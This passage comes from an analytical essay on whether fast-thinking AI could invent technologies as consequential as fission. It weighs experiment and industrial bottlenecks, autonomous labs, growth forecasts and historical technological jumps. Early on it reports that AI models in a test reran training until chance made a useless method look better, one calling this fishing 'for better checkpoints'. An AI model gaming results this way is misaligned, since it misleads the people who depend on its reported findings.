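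These results are evidence against the idea that today's models routinely invent things. They are weaker evidence against the premise that a system more capable than people could invent what people do not foresee. Models are also improving quickly. Fable 5.2 scored 82% by Epoch AI's standard in November, compared with 65% for the leaders in October. A result that reuses old ideas can still be surprising, as was the unit distance disproof, which consisted largely of old ideas in a new combination.

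The best attempt also matters more than the typical one, provided someone can tell which is best. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of a real discovery per attempt. In 10,000 attempts, it would make about ten. A check that made no errors would pick out only those ten. If the check wrongly passed 5% of failures, it would also let through about 500 false discoveries.

Fable 5 and Sol both produced false discoveries of this sort in Owen and Bye's test. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". For most new devices, the only way to catch such an error is to build one and measure it.

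## How much experiment and industry would slow invention

Even if a superintelligence could design a new device in an afternoon, building and testing it might take years. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their online supplement. Two of the hours are spent riding a horse to the shop and back, and one is spent in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes but leaves the hour in the shop unchanged, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast.

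Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help a computer only with the part of its work that they can share. If a fraction *p* of the time goes on something that becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, this approaches 1/(1 − *p*) but never exceeds it. Travelling takes two-thirds of the shopping trip, so even instant travel would make the trip only three times as fast.

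The same calculation shows roughly how far faster thinking could have shortened the six years and seven months between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test. Nobody has measured how much of that time was spent thinking, so the shares below are only illustrations.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Greatest possible speed-up | Time from discovery to test with instant thought |
|---|---|---|
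| 10% | 1.11 | 5 years 11 months |
| 30% | 1.43 | 4 years 7 months |
| 50% | 2 | 3 years 4 months |
| 90% | 10 | 8 months |
| 99% | 100 | 24 days |

If thinking took 30% of the time between the discovery of fission in December 1938 and the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, instant thought would have moved the test to the summer of 1943. This estimate is rough because physicists kept thinking while builders put up the factories. The American government took about three years after the discovery to commit to building a bomb, and faster thought would have shortened that delay only by persuading officials sooner.

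Still, faster thought alone could have sped up the last century's history tenfold only if thinking had taken more than 90% of the time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario with that speed-up, in which around 200 days separate the discovery of fission and the first nuclear test.

### Fewer and better tests

Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison with a shopping trip overstates how much experiments would slow invention. A faster car doesn't shorten the time spent in the shop, but better thinking can make a test unnecessary, sometimes because existing data already contain the answer. Researchers can also look for a quicker test, run several at once and separate the results afterwards, or build a device that will work whichever of their theories is true.

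People already adjust this way to how much time and money a test takes. Software engineers write programs that don't quite work and fix whatever breaks, because each attempt takes almost no time or money. Engineers who build space probes get the design right before launch and include general-purpose instruments, so that they can run new experiments remotely without sending another spacecraft.

The time saved by designing experiments well is sometimes easy to calculate. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take about ten years on average. A researcher could instead find the right one in a week by giving each chemical a ten-digit binary number and preparing ten dishes of the bacterium. The first dish gets every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second gets every chemical whose second digit is 1, and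 so on. The dishes where the bacteria die show which digits of the right chemical's number are 1, and the rest are 0. This works only if the chemicals don't interfere with one another, and in practice many would.

Quick, unreliable tests can also replace a slow, reliable one. If a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, the majority result of 15 such tests will be right 99.6% of the time, provided their errors are independent. If all 15 use the same faulty instrument, they will tend to be wrong together.

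Amdahl's law needs only a small change to allow for this. If better thinking also makes the physical work *r* times as fast, the speed-up becomes

1 / (*p*/*s* + (1 − *p*)/*r*)

If thinking takes 30% of the time needed to develop an invention, making thought instant would speed up development by a factor of 1.43. Also halving the time spent on physical work would raise that to 2.86. Even with instant thought, a tenfold speed-up would require the physical work to go seven times as fast.

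It is hard to see where a factor of seven would have come from for the bomb, because much of the physical work was production, not testing. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and cleverer experiments would not have reduced the amount that factories had to enrich. The Manhattan Project had already done some of what Yudkowsky and Soares advise. Its managers did not know which way of making bomb material would succeed, so they built plants to enrich uranium by three methods and reactors to make plutonium. This saved time but was enormously expensive.

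Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could shorten physical work by having better equipment made. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, for example, it might order one bacterium with the genes to make them all, or one that responded quickly to radio signals. These are guesses about what biology would permit. Engineers reportedly needed about 150 person-years to develop yeast that makes the main ingredient of a single malaria drug. A fast-thinking machine might get through the thinking quickly, but much of the work was growing altered yeast and measuring what it produced.

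### General relativity and the human genome

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. The first test on new data came on 29 May 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun. The photographs showed that the Sun's gravity bent starlight as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait for this test lasted eight years, and argue that it did not delay real progress because careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right.

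The wait was three and a half years, since Einstein completed the theory in November 1915. The eight-year figure counts from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction that was half the correct value. Astronomers tried to measure the bending of starlight at eclipses in 1912 and 1914, but rain stopped the first attempt and the First World War stopped the second. A good measurement in either year would have counted against that prediction, which Einstein later corrected without such a measurement.

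The correction to Mercury's orbit is good evidence for their view. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's equations accounted for the whole difference (43 seconds of arc a century) with nothing left to adjust. The data had been available for more than 50 years, and Einstein had worked on the problem on and off since 1907, so the delay came from the thinking.

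Mercury's orbit did not settle the matter for everyone, because dust near the Sun might also have disturbed it. The quicker tests that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would also have needed equipment that did not yet exist. They mention looking for the effects of black holes, but astronomers found the first convincing black hole in the early 1970s, after rockets had carried X-ray detectors above the atmosphere. They are right that clocks on a satellite would have given an answer within a day, but that test would first have required a satellite in orbit.

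The same clocks are an example of a design that works whether or not a prediction is right. According to relativity, a clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on one at sea level. Engineers gave an early test satellite, launched in 1977, a correction that they could switch on from the ground, so they didn't have to settle before the launch whether it was needed. They let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained time almost exactly as predicted, and switched the correction on. Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly write that the satellites carried two clocks, one corrected and one not.

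General relativity, however, is a theory, and nobody had to manufacture anything for it to be true. The other example, the Human Genome Project, is closer to engineering. Its planners expected to spend 15 years and $3 billion reading human DNA, and the project finished about two years early and $300 million under budget. Yudkowsky and Soares credit people who kept finding what slowed the work and improving it. The teams did produce most of the sequence in roughly 15 months in 1999 and 2000, using new machines that automated much of the work.

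The Human Genome Project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, though, which is a speed-up of only 1.15. The planners had counted on better machines from the start, and the 2003 sequence lacked about 8% of the genome, which researchers did not complete until 2022. The price of sequencing a human genome supports Yudkowsky and Soares better, since it fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 by 2020. People made this experimental method about 100,000 times cheaper, but it took them two decades and several generations of instruments.

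### What thinking alone cannot supply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published and thinking about it. The necessary data do not exist yet, and experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells do. He thinks physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

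Kelly overstates the point about colliders. Paul Dirac predicted the antielectron from an equation in 1931, the year before Carl Anderson found one in a cosmic-ray experiment. But nobody could have been confident that the particle existed until Anderson saw it. For many questions about ageing, there may be no such equation.

Kelly argues that simulation would not remove the difficulty, because a model runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check against reality that the omission did no harm. This is right, but it matters much more in some fields than in others. Astronomers can safely ignore nearly everything about a planet except its mass and motion, so a computer can simulate centuries of orbits in seconds, but nobody knows which details of a human body are safe to ignore. Kelly accepts that AI will make discovery significantly faster, and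 objects only to the idea that the results will be instant.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how little of the time needed to develop an invention can go to designing it. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled the vaccine's design two days later. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence appeared. Design took about 0.6% of that time, so doing it instantly would have made almost no difference. Most of the rest went on making doses, giving them to volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill.

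Yet 342 days was far faster than the previous record of about four years, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. The main time savings came from decades of earlier research and from how people organised the work. They overlapped testing stages that are usually done in sequence, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. A superintelligence could recommend organising work this way, but someone would still have to agree to it and pay for it.

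Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also use drug testing as their example. They think human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than AI's abilities will, as two of them argued the year before in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. But they criticise people who mention clinical trials as though that ended the discussion. They call the obstacle "only the *starting point* of analysis" and ask whether computer simulations or new rules could make trials faster. Their argument mostly concerns how quickly people adopt an invention. It applies less to a first working device, unless, as with a drug, proving that it works requires testing it on the public.

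In *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Nikita Sokolsky argues that a fundamentally new technology takes about 30 years. He counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first attempts to mass-produced aircraft, 36 from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine, and 40 from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in only 143 days, but its engineers could draw on 40 years of experience with aeroplanes. Since an AI would at first depend on human hands, Sokolsky predicts that it would need at least 30 years before it could do without them.

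These intervals include much besides experiment and construction. Nobody knew about fission for 33 of the 40 years before the bomb, and after its discovery the bomb took less than seven years. Sokolsky also cites submarines, but one of his readers objected that hardly anyone worked on them for long periods. His 27 years for aircraft run to mass production, although the Wrights had a working aeroplane after four. Sokolsky's cases are therefore poor evidence that building a first device takes 30 years, though they do suggest that spreading one through an economy often takes that long.

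Sokolsky is more convincing about factories. Even a pencil depends on logging, mining, shipping and millions of workers. He quotes another commenter, who explained that an AI could not simply take over a factory and have it make something new. Automated factories make particular products, need physical adjustment to make different ones, and rely on people to bring in materials and finish the goods. A reader replied that making a handful of pencils is much easier than supplying the world with them. That seems right, and it matters for inventions of which only a few copies are needed, such as a new laboratory instrument.

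The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder extends the point to the whole economy in *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024). She was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AI to set off explosive growth, with computing clusters that draw 100 gigawatts by 2030 and robot factories that build more robot factories. A typical power station supplies about one gigawatt. Hossenfelder asks who would mine and transport the materials, since making much more of one advanced product requires making more of every component in it. She expects a robot workforce to take decades to build.

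Hossenfelder nevertheless expects AI to find a lot without any new experiments, because no human can read the whole scientific literature. There is a precedent from 1986, when the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers, while others reported that fish oil made blood thinner. Apparently nobody had connected the two findings. Swanson did so just by reading, but doctors still needed a trial to find out whether fish oil helped patients. In a small one published three years later, it helped those whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

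### Laboratories that run themselves

Machines might run experiments faster than people can. In 2020 a group at the University of Liverpool described a wheeled robot that worked in an ordinary chemistry laboratory for about 21 hours a day. In eight days it carried out 688 experiments, using the results to choose what to try next, and found a mixture six times as good as the starting ones at using light to release hydrogen from water.

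The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory worked on inorganic materials, the family that includes the cuprate superconductors. In 2023 its operators reported that it had made 41 of 58 intended new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists, including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The robots had made the samples quickly, but in most cases the analysis software had apparently misidentified known materials with disordered atoms as new ones with ordered atoms.

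In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger trial with a general-purpose model. GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells, and the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes over six rounds. The best recipe reduced the cost of production by 40%. The trial replaced a long series of experiments with a few large batches, averaging about 6,000 tests each, much as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. However, it made a familiar process cheaper rather than producing a new kind of device.

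All three laboratories saved time on handling samples and on deciding what to do next. They could not make a chemical reaction finish sooner, and they worked with samples small enough to fit on a bench. Such laboratories could quite plausibly speed up the search for new drugs or superconductors tenfold, but they would do much less for fusion.

### A century of progress in ten years

Forethought makes the most detailed argument that physical limits will not prevent very rapid progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. Combined research effort would therefore rise very steeply once AI effort matched human effort.

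Progress would rise more slowly than effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. After allowing for both, Forethought calculates that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold. It rounds this up to 1,000-fold, then multiplies by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, which brings the requirement to 10,000-fold. Even in its cautious scenario, AI research effort grows about 10 million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, so Forethought concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

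The extra factor of ten is an assumption, and much depends on it. It assumes that enough extra thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, whereas under Amdahl's law it can do so only up to a fixed point. Economists often use a less restrictive rule, the Cobb–Douglas formula. If only the thinking becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes *s*<sup>*p*</sup> times as fast, where *p* is thinking's share of the job. Suppose that share is 30% and thinking becomes 10,000 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.43, while Cobb–Douglas gives 10,000<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 16. The bomb would still take more than four years under Amdahl's law, but only five months under Cobb–Douglas. Nobody has measured which rule is closer to the truth for new technology in general, and the answer surely differs between a drug and a power station.

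Forethought gives several reasons to expect abundant thought to achieve a lot. Researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. They could also re-use old data, and people would have a strong incentive to build more laboratories.

Forethought also points out that the rate of progress is an average over all fields, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth even with none in medicine or particle physics. That makes the forecast easier to believe but less relevant to new devices. A decade that brought a century's worth of progress in mathematics but only ten years' worth in engineering would not bring fusion power much closer.

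In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, imagines a vast population of superhuman AI agents. She thinks that "a year or two into this process" they would probably develop things like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. If Drexler's factories are 60 years away at the human pace, as titotal estimated, building them in two years would require a 30-fold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if faster thought can remove about 97% of the development time. This seems unlikely because so little experimental work has been done on mechanosynthesis, though a different route to molecular machines might need less experimental work.

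Cotra describes a possible route in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in biological laboratories until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but he thinks it might take decades to develop.

Lee also doubts that an AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, since much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this practical knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a clever enough system could recover the rest by trial and error. Her answer is reasonable, but faster thought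 does not speed up trial and error in a chip factory by much.

Industrial capacity could itself grow. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages of growth, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories staffed by robots, and finally uses nanotechnology. According to the paper, the first stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and the number of robot factories could then double about once a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from statistics on American industry.

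These forecasts are hard to compare because they count from different dates.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Counting from |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A century of progress within ten years | When AI research effort matches human effort |
| Cotra | Molecular nanotechnology or similar in a year or two | When many superhuman AI agents are at work |
| Binder | Output doubles about every year | When machines do all the work |
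| Sokolsky | At least 30 years until AI can do without human hands | When human-level AI arrives |
| Cotra | AI that needs no humans, more likely than not within ten years | The time of the debate |
| Lee | Less than a 10% chance of the same within 20 years | The time of the debate |

### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI objected in July 2026 that people who make such forecasts have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. A nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, whoever is doing it. Forecasts of economic growth don't help much, because even if the world economy grew a hundredfold, that would not reveal whether anyone had built a nanofactory. Epoch AI proposed a procedure with three steps:

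1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies of it are running, how fast they think and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would use.

Epoch AI argues that people can estimate the least a superintelligence could achieve even if they cannot predict what it would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs would fail, a superintelligence might still succeed, but the estimate would at least show what it had to do better.

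Epoch AI could think of only one public example of such an estimate, *The AI industrial explosion part 4* by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. It calculates how fast a solar power industry could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. The central quantity is the energy payback time, which is how long a panel takes to supply as much energy as was used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and supplies 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and this limits how fast the industry can grow.

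Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designed one to last one year. It is a thin plastic film, like the sheets farmers spread over crops, with light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. A square metre would take about 4.1 megajoules to make and would supply 40 watts on average, so it would generate that much energy in 28 hours. Adding cables, converters, batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line raises the time to 10.4 days.

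The factories also take energy to build. In an industry that grows quickly, most factories are new and have not yet made much, so their cost weighs more heavily on each panel. Binder's estimates lead to a quadratic equation for the growth rate λ, measured per day:

10.4λ + 154λ² = 1

The first term is the energy in the power system and the second is the energy in the factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, so the industry could double in 13 days. Without the factory term, the doubling time would be about seven days. Including the time needed to process materials and build factories raises it to 16 days.

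Binder admits that some of the parts are unproven. His batteries depend on a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests (a year is 8,760 hours). Early failures would matter less than they do today, because a system that recouped its investment in ten days could break down after three months and still support rapid growth. Expanding the design to about 100 terawatts, roughly five times the power the world uses now, would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium. However, seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could probably avoid caesium.

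Binder's study carefully answers a narrower question than Epoch AI's. He allows for "decades of engineering advances" before the growth begins, so he does not estimate how long an AI would take to make them. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

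Binder calculates that if robots replaced workers but production methods otherwise stayed the same, free energy would raise the economy's maximum growth rate by only about 30%, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. He suspects that robots and computer chips might limit growth even more. According to the commenter whom Sokolsky quotes, a chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a factory. An industry that doubled every 16 days would double six to ten times in that period, growing to between 70 and 1,400 times its size, so it would have to start making the chips it needed while it was still that much smaller.

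## Whether an undiscovered technology could matter as much as fission

A machine that invented quickly might still invent nothing more important than better batteries and cheaper paint. The fifth premise, that some undiscovered technologies could matter as much as fission did, therefore needs its own evidence. The historical record is one source, since it gives some idea of how often discoveries that large occur.

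### Sudden jumps in technology

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts collected past records, such as the tallest structure or the fastest Atlantic crossing, and measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record was. If a record stood at 600 after rising by 2 units a year, and then reached 800 five years later, it would have made 100 years of progress in 5. AI Impacts would count that as a jump of 95 years. It calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if it breaks clearly from a clear earlier trend.

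AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found large, robust jumps in 12 of them (32%). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused these jumps.

| Event | Date | Record | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
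| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
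| Yttrium cuprate superconductor | 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

The figure for nuclear weapons is easy to reproduce. Gunpowder, which dates from around the year 800, is about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1942 the best chemical explosive was about 1.8 times as powerful as TNT, a 3.6-fold improvement in 1,142 years. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT, or 2,500 times as powerful as the best chemical explosive. At the old rate, that improvement would have taken

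1,142 × ln(2,500) ÷ ln(3.6) ≈ 7,000 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports that the jump still equals more than 3,000 years of progress under other assumptions about the earlier trend. Explosives also kept improving, and the best one in 1960 was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, according to Grace (2015) in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*.

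A jump measured in years is a poor guide to importance, however, because any advance looks enormous after a long period of slow progress. The height of the tallest structures rose from 5 metres to 13 over 7,000 years, and then the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres. The same formula makes that a jump of about 11,500 years, much larger than the one for nuclear weapons. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years. The Paris Gun could send a shell 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city.

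The telegraph mattered far more, though its first cable across the Atlantic was barely usable. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. It failed after about a month.

Some of the most beneficial inventions caused no jump. AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis after penicillin. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* gives another example, the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser. Roughly half of humanity now depends on food grown with that fertiliser. The study therefore misses some discoveries that mattered as much as fission and includes others that mattered much less.

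### Whether fission is an outlier

The 32% figure is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably had no interest in jumps. Sempere judged that 12 of them (24%) had made a big jump at some point, and guessed that about 4 (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. One reader thought even that might be too high, since a field as broad as robotics contains many technologies and counts if any one of them jumped.

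Fission is unusual even among the jumps. Grace points out that new forms of energy are rare in human history. Most inventions also start out nearly useless. *Observed patterns* says the first laser had at least as great a physical advantage over other lights as the bomb had over chemical explosives, but had little practical use. It calls the first nuclear weapon the clearest exception to this pattern. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that physics allowed no feeble early version. If people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and done a little weapons research each year, they would still have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones.

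The bomb was much less exceptional in cost. In 2014 dollars, the bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development, while actual TNT had cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the first price covers a whole weapon and the second only the explosive. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be steadier on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements. But Nielsen's figure for a later American hydrogen bomb works out to about $8 a ton in 2023 dollars, so the price of the first bombs did not indicate what later ones would cost.

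No future fuel can improve on fission by as much as fission improved on burning carbon. Fission releases roughly 2.5 million times as much energy per kilogram as burning carbon, but it already converts 0.09% of the fuel's mass to energy, so no fuel can release more than about 1,100 times as much as fission does. A jump as large as fission's would have to be in some other measure, such as the energy computers use, where the gap between present chips and Landauer's limit is still wide enough to allow one.

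There are general reasons to expect such discoveries to be rare. In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a debate between AI safety researchers, Rob Bensinger says he thinks history looks more like a well-designed game, in which players mostly gain small advantages, than one in which somebody keeps finding a cheat code that makes its first user invincible. He expects the other participants to agree. Paul Christiano adds that making anything valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that more people search where the rewards are greater.

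Fission is an outlier, and anyone who treats it as typical will expect too much of the next discovery. Nielsen thinks physicists and chemists are more willing than economists to believe that large surprises remain in nature, because they have repeatedly seen simple rules produce astonishing results. Their experience is relevant, but it is a selected sample, since people remember and teach the astonishing results.

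The premise needs only one such technology, though. If each of *n* undiscovered technologies has an independent chance *q* of mattering as much as fission, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Grace guesses that there were about 70 advances in basic science in the 20th century on the scale of the cuprate superconductors. If fission was one of them and none of the others mattered as much, *q* is 1 in 70. With 60 technologies waiting, as in the earlier illustration of Little's law, the chance that at least one would matter as much as fission is 58%. It falls to 8% if only 6 are waiting, or to 6% if 60 are waiting and *q* is 1 in 1,000. Nobody has measured *q* or the number of technologies waiting, so history makes the premise plausible but doesn't show that it is likely.

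### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Fission might have mattered even more if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. Only a large state could afford the factories that made material for the first bombs, and just nine states have nuclear weapons today. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a history in which Szilard realises in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal.

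Suppose a nuclear bomb could be made from common materials such as glass. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government that banned nuclear physics would leave many expelled students wondering what the danger was, and some would work it out. It could ban glass, but broken pieces would lie around for decades. If only one person in ten million were willing to use such a bomb, the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion would include about 230 of them, each able to destroy a city.

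Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back. They haven't drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing crimes or at solving global problems together. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question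 but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Physicists now know that glass, metal and a battery cannot make a nuclear bomb, so the story is not evidence that such a shortcut exists. It does show that a technology's power is separate from the difficulty of making it. In 1933 nobody knew how hard a nuclear bomb would be to make. An undiscovered technology could therefore matter as much as fission while being less powerful, if many more people could use it.

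### A planet without fire

In an example that keeps the real laws of nature, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Each grain has a thin coat of magnesium oxide, left over from a time when the air held a little oxygen. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd.

Eventually they learn enough chemistry to make some oxygen and an intense spark, and the sand catches fire. Magnesium burns so hot that it can take the oxygen out of carbon dioxide:

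2Mg + CO<sub>2</sub> → 2MgO + C

Each kilogram of magnesium releases about 17 megajoules this way, roughly as much as dry wood does in ordinary air. The heat ignites the neighbouring grains, and the atmosphere keeps supplying oxygen, so the fire could spread across the planet. The inhabitants were safe only as long as they didn't know enough chemistry to start the fire.

Nielsen admits he did only basic checks on the chemistry. His example of the planet also has at least two weaknesses. Magnesium is so reactive that it almost never occurs naturally as a metal, and lightning or a meteorite might well have lit the sand before intelligent life evolved.

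A thought experiment like this can show that known physical laws allow an easily triggered catastrophe that nobody suspects, but it doesn't help estimate how many real planets are like the imaginary one, or whether Earth is.

### Why it has not already happened

The objection about lightning is an instance of a more general argument that if a catastrophe were easy to trigger, chance would already have triggered it. Nielsen discusses ice-nine, an imaginary form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. Water on Earth has been through a vast range of conditions, so if ice-nine could form easily, it would have frozen the oceans long ago.

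This argument from survival is strongest where nature has already done the same thing many times. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than particle colliders produce, so colliders are very unlikely to destroy it. A reader of the *Conversation* thought similar reasoning could have reassured people in 1800 about a future superbomb. Common materials come together in new ways all the time without exploding, so a bomb would probably need something rare and expensive, and a large organisation to build it. Another reader replied that nobody in 1800 knew about cosmic rays or natural reactors, and that anyone able to look back must have survived so far. But survivors can also look at other planets, which could have been destroyed without killing the people observing them.

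Nielsen's main reply is that chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the matter can search for the dangerous ones. For example, a protein chain of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, can have 20<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>130</sup>, different sequences. The Earth contains about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms. If every atom had tried a new sequence a trillion times a second since the Earth formed, they would have tried only about 10<sup>79</sup> sequences.

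Fission supports this reply. Uranium ore at Oklo became a reactor by chance, but there is no sign that a bomb ever formed naturally, and people built one within seven years of discovering fission. Our survival is therefore good evidence against a catastrophe that weather, volcanoes or kitchen accidents could set off, but poor evidence against one that needs a precise arrangement of matter. Nielsen does not think ice-nine or an easy nuclear bomb is likely.

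The sheer number of possible technologies also makes it less likely that anyone will find a particular dangerous one. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that people will only ever invent a tiny fraction of them, however long they explore. A machine would explore faster, but it too would miss nearly all of them.

### The Castle Bravo test

People can also come across a danger while searching for something else. In a 1954 test code-named Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers had calculated a yield equal to 6 million tons of TNT, with a likely range of 4 to 8 million. The actual yield was 15 million tons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react, but it did. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing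 boat.

The designers were outstanding scientists who thought they understood the problem, but a material they had chosen reacted in a way they did not expect. The reaction involved no new law of nature.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and colleagues calculated that it would not. Bostrom considers it lucky that physicists got that calculation right and the yield of Castle Bravo wrong, rather than the reverse. How lucky depends on the calculation's margin for error, since a mistake by a factor of 2.5 does no harm if the margin is a thousandfold but could be fatal if it is only twofold.

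The Castle Bravo test is good evidence that experts can miss a large effect in their own field. It is weaker evidence that an undiscovered technology could matter as much as fission, because the bomb was 2.5 times as powerful as expected, whereas the first nuclear weapons were 2,500 times as powerful for their weight as anything before them.

### The Friendly World Hypothesis

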